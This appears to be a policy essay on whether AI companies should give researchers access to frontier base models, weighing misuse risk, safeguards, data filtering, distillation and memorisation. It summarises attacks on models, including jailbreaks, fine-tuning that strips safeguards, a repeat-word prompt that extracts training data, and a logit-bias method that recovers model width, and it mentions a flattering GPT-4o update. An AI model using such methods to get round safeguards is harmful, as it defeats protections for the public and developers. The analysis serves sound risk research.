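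A separate group, Lee and colleagues, translated seven steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion. At each strength, the translated vectors had the same effect as the larger model's own vectors. Each of the two studies used less than $80 of computing time.

These results are encouraging, but the jumps in size are small. The largest is eightfold, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The researchers also needed access to both models to work out the translation. Outsiders would have only the analog, so the company would have to do that step and report honestly whether it had worked. And in the backdoor experiment, the researchers already knew what the fault was and that the larger models had it. Removing a known fault is easier than using a small model to discover an unknown fault in a large one.

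Upadhyay and colleagues also point to Meta's Llama models, which researchers have used in more than 60 peer-reviewed studies to develop safety and interpretability tools. This is good evidence that researchers will use open weights if they get them. But Llama was not a scaled-down copy of a larger secret model, so its popularity is no evidence that such a copy would predict the original's behaviour.

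They put the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1 per cent of a frontier model's training budget. This looks far too low if the analog really has to see the same data. Their budget allows 5,700 chip-hours, at a cost of $70,053, for training it from scratch. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in training is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. With 8 billion parameters and the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used, $C$ is about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 1.1 million hours, costing about $13.5 million at the same hourly price. In 5,700 hours it could process only about 170 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of the data. Upadhyay and colleagues expect savings because the company can reuse its data and training software, but this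 reuse does not reduce the computation required. A frontier company could afford the larger sum. If it spent only the smaller one, its analog would be a poor guide to the effects of the rest of the data.

The proposal also doesn't guarantee access to a base model. It has companies post-train the analog by distillation from the frontier model, so a company could comply by releasing only a small assistant. Researchers who want base models would need the analog's weights from before post-training as well. Companies have to produce those weights anyway, so releasing them would take almost no extra work, but the rule would have to require it.

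With that change, analogs would be most useful for questions about a single company's data and training recipe, which nobody can answer with another company's open model. Researchers could, for example, measure calibration before and after post-training, or check whether a habit such as flattery was already present in the small base model. If they found a problem, they would have good reason to ask the company to look for it in the full-sized model. If they found none, they could conclude much less, because some behaviour may appear only at the frontier scale, as Upadhyay and colleagues accept. They want standard tests of how faithfully an analog matches its original, but only the company could run those tests on the original.

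## Misuse of models that do not refuse

Researchers can answer some questions about a frontier model only with the company's own base model at full size. The companies' most serious reason for keeping it private is that somebody might use it to do harm. Their case rests on four claims:

1. A base model has little refusal behaviour.
2. Someone with bad intent could get useful help from it.
3. That help would go beyond what the person could get elsewhere.
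4. Giving researchers access would let such a person in.

All four claims have to be true for the argument to work. The claims about the model itself are largely true, and most of the disagreement is about what the model would add and who would get to use it.

### What a base model offers someone with bad intent

Base models refuse some harmful requests, but no company could rely on this as a safeguard, because the user writes the document that the model continues.

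Although base models are awkward to use, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that open-weight base models could be about as risky as models fine-tuned for harm.

The awkwardness of base models is a bigger obstacle to misuse in long tasks with tools, such as breaking into a company's network, because formatting errors add up. Fine-tuning removes this obstacle, since developers use it to turn base models into assistants. A company that lets outsiders fine-tune its base model should therefore assume they could make a helpful-only model from it. Outsiders who can only sample text get a less useful model, because it is still awkward to use and lacks any skills that later training would have added.

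### Marginal risk in biology and hacking

A dangerous answer from a base model matters less if the user could have found it with a search engine. Marginal risk is the harm that a release or an access scheme adds to what would have happened without it. In simplified form:

$$\text{marginal risk} = N\,(p_1 - p_0)\,H$$

Here $N$ is the number of people with bad intent who get access, and $H$ is the harm from one success. The chance that one of these people succeeds is $p_1$ with the base model and $p_0$ with everything else available, including textbooks, open-weight models and commercial assistants with weak safeguards. If $p_0$ is 2 per cent and $p_1$ is 3 per cent, the base model adds one percentage point to the chance of success.

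Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, a large open-weight model, "Limited" in four risk categories, including biological weapons and hacking. The rating means that Beam does not materially change the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

People can already download models that outscore human experts on some biology tests. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models, including Beam. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, Beam scored 52 per cent and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4, compared with 21.1 for human experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, every model scored at least 48 per cent, compared with a reference score of 31 for experts. Reflection AI also sent the models 398 high-risk biology requests. Beam refused 64.6 per cent of them, but ten of the 13 models refused at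 most 35.9 per cent.

Anyone with enough hardware can therefore already run an assistant that beats experts on these tests and usually doesn't refuse. A base model of similar ability would add little to what they can already do. But Reflection AI was judging its own product, and it compared Beam only with other open-weight models. The conclusion doesn't apply to a company whose newest base model is stronger than any model people can download.

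Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss a gradual increase in total risk. Suppose developers accept any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by less than 0.5 percentage points. Ten releases that each add 0.2 points would all pass but together raise the chance by two points. Each release also makes the next one look more ordinary.

High scores on written tests do not prove that a model would help anyone in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that refusals added little protection.

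Practical work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without instruction on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

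Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

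This trial is the best public evidence that a chatbot does not turn a novice into a virologist, but it covers models from mid-2025. Newer models may make fewer of those mistakes, and people have had more practice in using them. The trial also compared people who had AI with people who had none. Anyone who might misuse a base model already has access to good AI assistants, so a base model of similar strength would have added less than the effect Hong and colleagues measured, though a much stronger one could add more.

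Earlier trials are also inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several with human participants. Two from 2024 found no significant benefit, while a later one reported performance 2.53 times as good with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as good with Claude Sonnet 4. The studies used different tasks, so the increase alone does not show a trend.

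Test scores are a better guide to practical danger in hacking than in biology, because hacking has no laboratory stage to slow an attacker down. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on security tasks, which is roughly the head start a frontier model could give an attacker. The marginal risk also depends heavily on whether the company allows fine-tuning.

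Defenders benefit from better models too, but perhaps not as much as attackers do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in July 2026 that biology may strongly favour the attacker. A capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. Amodei wants models to be tested before release to settle such questions.

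### Public weights, open interfaces and monitored accounts

Many warnings about releasing models concern those whose weights anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set these models apart: more people can get them, users can customise them more, users can adapt and run them on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw them, and the developer cannot monitor their use. Hosting a base model for a few researchers avoids most of these problems.

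| Arrangement | Who can use the base model | What the company can see | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing | Nothing about existing copies |
| Open interface | Anyone who signs up | Prompts and outputs | Close accounts, improve filters or withdraw the model |
| A few monitored accounts | People the company has approved | Prompts and outputs, in amounts that staff can review | The same, and ask a known person for an explanation |

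*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's control over two of its models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not replace every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Users have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards.

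*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers should set stricter limits for open-weight releases than for hosted models with the same abilities. It also points out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much hardware and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That protection disappears when a company hosts the model, because the company supplies the hardware.

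The risk of misuse also depends on the number of users. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a base model to attempt serious harm. An open interface with two million users would let in about 20 such people. A programme with 100 researchers would have about a one in 1,000 chance of admitting even one. Even if such people were 50 times as common among successful applicants as in the general public, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

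These rates are invented, and a trained biologist or hacker could do more with a model than an average customer could. Someone could also steal a researcher's account, so a company would have to check applicants and secure their accounts. A small monitored programme would still be far less dangerous than public weights, so the risks of publishing a base model are a poor reason to refuse access to 100 known people.

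A single success could still do enormous damage. In a 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those deaths would come from adding somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. Adding exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so an estimate of 100,000 implies an increase nearer 0.3 points.

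Greenblatt nevertheless thought that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside safety researchers could use them to reduce the risk of losing control of later AI systems. Greenblatt added that the benefits of open release would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. This is a reason to support hosted access, which offers much of the research value without releasing the weights.

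### Safeguards outside the model

A company that hosts a base model can use safeguards that do not depend on refusal training. It can run classifiers on prompts and outputs, log what each researcher does, check who holds each account, and close an account if something looks wrong.

Anthropic reports that experts spent more than 3,000 hours testing a prototype of its classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around the safeguards on many subjects. Newer versions have a moderate running cost. But Anthropic developed the system for assistants, and a base model may write a novel, a forum thread or a laboratory manual. The classifiers would probably need retraining on many more kinds of text and might make more mistakes.

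Output filters also distort research on what a base model tends to write. Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 continuations of a thriller to find out how often the villain confesses. The filter blocks 60 of them, and 282 of the remaining 940 contain a confession. That is 30 per cent of the visible texts, but the share of all 1,000 could be from 28.2 to 34.2 per cent, depending on how many of the blocked texts contain a confession.

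The damage varies greatly with the research question.

| Research | Likely effect of classifiers |
|---|---|
| Calibration on ordinary exam questions | Very little |
| Interpretability on harmless prompts | Very little |
| Simulated people with violent or extreme views | Blocks some answers, so the rest look milder than they should |
| Counting refusals in a base model | Blocks the harmful requests that make up the test |
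| Log-probability of a dangerous sentence | Blocks the sentence before the model can score it |
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Stops most of the work |

If classifiers would block an approved research project, a company could switch them off for that project only and monitor its logs more closely. Most researchers in the first two rows would never need this exemption.

Logging and account checks can also cause problems for researchers. A researcher may not want a company to see an unpublished idea or a critical study in progress, and a social scientist may have promised participants that no company would receive their answers. Strict identity checks could exclude pseudonymous researchers such as janus, unless the company kept their real names private.

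Fine-tuning is harder to police than sampling because it lets a researcher change how the model behaves later. Casper and colleagues note that researchers in several studies removed models' safeguards through company-hosted fine-tuning services. A company could screen the training data and test the fine-tuned model before returning access to it, though both would take time. The company could also start by allowing only sampling and log-probabilities, which are enough for most of the work on simulation and calibration.

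### Filtering the pretraining data

Classifiers and account checks leave dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead try to keep it out by removing documents about a subject before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this on biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms. Any document containing at least two of them went to a small classifier, which either kept or removed it. More than 90 per cent of documents passed the first check, so the classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the first check had flagged. This removed 8.4 per cent of the main pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of those in the final stage,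 including many harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. On a version of the biology test that did not show the possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance, but their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, while existing safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within several hundred steps.

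That resistance is impressive compared with other methods, but it is inexpensive to overcome. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker with a suitable data set could undo the filtering for less than $100 of computing. Finding the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 to make the biology data and tests they used, along with related sets.

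Maiwald and colleagues also filtered virus data from the training data of models that predict protein sequences instead of text. In larger models, filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more and took more computing to reverse. But even the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, regained its performance after about $80 of fine-tuning on the missing data.

Easy reversal of the filtering is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download. It matters much less for a hosted base model, because the company can decline to fine-tune it on virus papers. The company would still have to watch for people who paste the missing information into a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

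Other work suggests that the choice of filter matters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, filtering multiplied the computing needed to reach the same performance in medicine by 7,000. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had a more modest result with weapons information. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they reduced a model's above-chance score on harmful questions by a third while preserving its useful abilities.

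The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Removing virology papers takes away facts that a model has few other ways to learn, whereas it can pick up rudeness from almost any source. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can reduce a model's skill at attacking computers without reducing its skill at defending them. They also cite a study in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss, and developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why.

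Filtering training data has little effect on research into calibration, survey answers or most kinds of fiction. But researchers can't use a filtered model to measure dangerous biological knowledge, and filtering may weaken research on ordinary biology. It also affects studies of what models learn from human text, because the developer has removed part of that text.

The timing of filtering is a bigger problem for researchers who want to compare a base model with its assistant. A company that has already pretrained its flagship on unfiltered data would have to pretrain a second model, at great expense, to offer a filtered one. Researchers still could not use the second model to find out what post-training changed in the flagship, because the flagship came from a different base model. Filtering helps with this comparison only if the company filters the flagship's own pretraining data, which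 would also take the removed knowledge away from legitimate customers.

### Knowledge that a company can switch off

Modular pretraining is an attempt to avoid that choice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that collects dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and harmful purposes, in parts of a model that the owner can switch off. AE Studio, a research company, did the work with Anthropic.

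Their method, called GRAM, adds small groups of neurons to every layer. Each group, or module, belongs to one subject, such as virology. The output of the enlarged part of a layer is:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the general-purpose part and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. With four modules there are $2^4$, or 16, possible configurations. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a company that turns virology on for a biosecurity laboratory and leaves it off for everyone else.

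During training, the model processes a virology document with both the general-purpose part and the virology module switched on. Training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the general-purpose part (with probability one half in the main experiment), so more of the new knowledge collects in the module. On general text, the researchers occasionally switched on a random module too, so that the model would work with or without it.

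Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With GRAM, switching off a subject's module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and performance on general text stayed close to normal. GRAM produced the five configurations they compared from one training run, whereas data filtering would have needed five.

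GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. The researchers measured this with the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology, for example, means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model, trained on everything, did after 60 per cent of its training. The average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Filtering did worse because unlabelled documents on those subjects went into the general training data, whereas GRAM seemed to steer much of what the model learned from them into the right modules.

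At a ratio of 0.60, a model still has considerable knowledge of the removed subject. The gap between having a module on and off widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but only relative to ordinary models of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. They also tested only small attacks, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens for each subject, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used.

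GRAM's main advantage for base-model research is that different users can work with the same trained model. A company could give most researchers the base model with its virology and cybersecurity modules off, then let them test the assistant with the same modules off. They could then study what post-training changed without access to those modules. Researchers measuring dangerous knowledge could apply to have one module switched on.

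That plan depends on untested assumptions. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would keep the knowledge in its modules or spread it through the rest of the model. They measured how well models predicted text, not whether someone could use them to complete a harmful task. Some harmful skills may be too closely tied to useful ones to separate. A mechanism that runs partly through a missing module would also look incomplete to interpretability researchers, or might not appear at all.

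A company would have to choose the subjects and build the modules before pretraining, so it could not add GRAM to an existing base model. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

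## Distillation, trade secrets and memorised text

Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to keep a base model private. A competitor could train its own model on the outputs. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to learn how the company built the model and how good its pretraining is. A base model also sometimes reproduces its training data, which may include copyrighted books and personal details. Companies need different safeguards for these risks. For example, limiting the number of tokens per researcher makes copying a model very slow, but it doesn't stop someone from extracting a page of a novel.

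### Two ways to copy a model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. In the simplest version, the teacher writes text and the developer trains the student on it like any other text. In a richer version, the developer records the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token and trains the student to match. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, used this loss:

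$$L = -\sum_x P_T(x \mid x_c)\,\log P_S(x \mid x_c)$$

Here $x_c$ is the text so far, $x$ is a possible next token, and $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose that after "She put the kettle on the", the teacher gives "stove" 50 per cent, "hob" 30 and "table" 20, while the student gives them 60, 20 and 20. The loss is 1.06, and it would fall to its minimum of 1.03 if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

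With sampled text, the student learns from only one word. Its loss is 0.51 if that word is "stove" and 1.61 if it is "hob" or "table". Over many samples at a temperature of 1, these losses also average 1.06. Sampled text therefore trains the student towards the same probabilities, but less efficiently.

The Gemma Team tested distillation by training a 2-billion-parameter model twice, on 500 billion tokens each time. The version trained on a larger model's probabilities averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the version trained from scratch. The team then used distillation to train its released 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens.

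Google ran the teacher on its own machines, but an outside researcher would have to collect the probabilities through an API. If each researcher could use 50 million tokens a month, a hundred of them would need 133 years to cover 8 trillion tokens. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so storing the full set of probabilities for each of the 8 trillion tokens would take about 4 million terabytes at two bytes per probability.

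A rival might settle for distilling the model. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters to test when distillation is worthwhile. Distillation used computing power more efficiently than ordinary pretraining when the teacher already existed and the student's training stayed below a certain length, which grew with the student's size. With enough data and computing power, ordinary pretraining did at least as well.

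Those conditions would suit someone copying a model, since another company has already paid for the teacher. But a monthly supply of 50 million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions used in a modern pretraining run. Busbridge and colleagues also found that improving the teacher eventually made some students worse, because the small models could no longer match its predictions.

### What rivals have tried to copy

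A monthly token limit that makes copying a base model hopeless would hardly slow down a rival copying an assistant's reasoning, because teaching a model useful skills takes far less data than pretraining. If 4 billion tokens of reasoning traces were enough for the rival's purpose, collecting them at 50 million tokens a month per researcher would take 80 researcher-months, which a hundred colluding accounts could complete in under a month.

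Known cases suggest that rivals want a model's reasoning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it tried to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for use in reinforcement learning, and uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
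| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the three campaigns collected about 16 billion tokens. That is four times as many as in the example above, but only 0.2 per cent of what Google used to train Gemma 2.

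According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

These cases leave open whether rivals want base models, because neither company was selling access to its current ones. But the abilities on Anthropic's list depend heavily on post-training, and DeepSeek and Moonshot already have strong base models of their own. A rival might still use a few million tokens of access to score samples of its own training data and pick out the useful ones. That would give it a modest advantage, far smaller than having a copy of the model.

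A base model whose mid-training included reasoning traces, as Olmo 3's did, can write such traces. A company worried about this could offer an earlier checkpoint, which would also suit researchers who study what models learn from ordinary human text.

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who recently worked at Ai2, thinks companies are exaggerating the problem. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) describes the campaign against distillation as largely "regulatory capture", meaning that companies are using regulation to protect themselves from competition. Lambert argues that Anthropic has published little technical evidence and would gain considerable economic security from a ban on the Chinese models. He adds that if Anthropic's technology is as powerful as the company believes, it should be able to secure its own API.

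Lambert, who also has a stake in the dispute, objects mainly to the proposed remedies. He accepts that foreign companies used Claude and that Anthropic should try to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic has described how it identified the culprits, for instance by matching account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has not published the data, so outsiders cannot check its findings.

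Anthropic found that the copiers most often set up fraudulent accounts through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so it has good reason to check who is applying for research access. The average account in these campaigns produced only about 670 exchanges, so a limit on each account would not have stopped them. But giving access to a hundred researchers whose identities a company has confirmed would add very little to what rivals can already take through its commercial service.

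### Finding a model's width from its log-probabilities

Log-probabilities can also give away part of a model's design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how to use them to find a model's width, the number of values it uses to represent the text at each position. In its last step, the model multiplies those values by a fixed matrix to get a logit for every token:

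$$z = Wh$$

Here $h$ is the list of values, $W$ is the matrix and $z$ is the list of logits. A model may have 100,000 possible tokens but a width of only a few thousand, so its logits cannot vary independently.

Imagine a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens. The first logit equals the first value, the second equals the second value, and the third is their sum. Whatever the prompt, the third logit will be the sum of the other two. An outsider who collects logits from several prompts can discover this rule and conclude that only two of the three numbers are free to vary. For a real model, the outsider puts the logits from thousands of prompts into a table and calculates its rank, the number of independent directions in which they vary. The rank gives the width. (Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because within one prediction they differ from the logits by the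 same amount for every token.)

APIs usually return log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues got around this with logit bias, a setting that lets a customer raise any token's score enough for it to appear in that list. For less than $20, they recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation, and found the models' widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also worked out, but did not publish, the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000.

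OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. A company can stop customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities, or add a little noise to the values to make the rank harder to determine. Noise would also blur small differences that researchers want to measure, so restricting the combination is better for science.

Knowing the width used to tell a rival more than it does now. In a standard model of the GPT-3 type, the number of parameters is roughly:

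$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ the width. A model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 has about 1.2 billion parameters. The formula doesn't work for the many large models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that now use only some of their parameters for each token. Even for a standard model, someone who knows only the width can't work out the number of layers, the training data or the training method.

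The attack works on assistants as well as base models, so a company that already sells log-probabilities for its assistant would reveal little more by hosting the base model. Most researchers also need different data than an attacker does. A researcher scoring a passage reads one value for each token in it. An attacker using such scores to find a width of 8,192 would have to score more than 8,192 different next tokens after each of more than 8,192 prompts. Those requests would return about 67 million values and follow a repetitive pattern that the company could recognise in its logs.

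### What pretraining loss discloses

Anyone who can read a model's log-probabilities can also calculate its loss on a text of their choice. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model "I really like" and reads the probability of "chocolate". If the probability is 40 per cent, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.4, about 0.92. The average loss over all the tokens is the log-perplexity, the measure that OpenAI published in November 2026.

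OpenAI had kept these figures private for years. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called such disclosures rare.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (虎嗅网, 2026). OpenAI's models began to produce a run of new results on open mathematical problems when their log-perplexity reached about 0.76. These three figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct next token.

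Competitors can learn something from the curve about where OpenAI's progress came from. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's gains in that period must have come almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

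The exact values are uncertain. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. OpenAI also says its test set is small.

Careful observers had already guessed much of this. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) matched the acceleration that METR found to public information. Many people believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming together. Cotra and Denain place the change in the trend around the same time, in February 2026. gw also guessed from the labels on OpenAI's chart that either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same base model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

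None of these figures would allow a rival to reproduce the improvement. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which OpenAI did not publish. That would reveal much more, because it would show how efficient the company's methods had become. The methods themselves are even more valuable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if companies agreed to a limit on loss but kept improving their algorithms, someone could leak or steal the unused discoveries and speed up other developers. Researchers who send prompts to a hosted model never see those algorithms.

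Hosting a base model would reveal more than a published curve in one respect, because outsiders could choose the test text and compare different companies' models. They would have to adjust for differences between tokenizers. If one model has an average loss of 2.0 per token with tokens averaging 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.3 with tokens averaging 5 bytes, the second has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per byte (0.46, compared with 0.50), so it predicts the text better.

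A company whose pretraining had fallen behind might want to avoid that comparison, but the public could benefit from it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set. They also warn that a company could manipulate its own figure. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could still be extremely capable. They want auditors to look for subtler versions of this trick by examining training methods and trying to draw out hidden abilities. If companies agree to limits based on loss, outside access to base models would be one way to check compliance.

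### Memorised books and personal data

Base models recite their training data more readily than assistants do, because pretraining teaches a model to predict how documents continue. If a passage appeared many times in the data, the best prediction after its opening words is often the rest of the passage. Post-training makes recitation less common, because assistants are trained to answer questions rather than continue documents and may refuse to recite a book, but it does not remove the memorised text from the model.

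In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could be made to reproduce memorised training data. They asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it began producing other text instead, and it output training data at 150 times its normal rate. For about $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 memorised passages, some containing people's contact details.

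Researchers can measure memorisation more precisely with log-probabilities, without having the model generate the text. If a model gives each of the next 50 tokens in a book a probability of 98.6 per cent, it has about a 50 per cent chance of writing all 50 correctly. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used this approach in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025) and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. But the models had not memorised most of the books they tested.

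Commercial assistants can also recite books at length. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8 per cent of one *Harry Potter* book almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3, without having to bypass any safeguards. With a jailbreak, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4 per cent. Keeping a base model private therefore does not prevent extraction, although access to the base model would make it easier.

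The legal consequences depend on the country. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organisation, in a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. The court held that lyrics memorised in a model count as a copy. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model that did not store copyrighted pictures was not itself an infringing copy.

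American judges have paid more attention to what users receive. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The judge noted that the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude gave users infringing copies, and that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent this. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books it had downloaded. Also in June 2025, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* relied partly on evidence that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books.

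These rulings all came from lower courts, but they give companies a reason to be cautious. A base model without an output filter lacks the protection that Anthropic had in *Bartz*. Researchers might also find evidence that helps the other side in a lawsuit, which may be a greater danger to a company than losing a few book sales. High log-probabilities for a long passage strongly suggest that it was in the training data.

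A company could block any output that matches a long run of text in its training data. This would have little effect on research into calibration or survey answers, but someone with access to log-probabilities could still detect memorised text. To prevent this, the company would also have to refuse to score long published passages, which would hinder research on memorisation and some studies of how models recognise authors.

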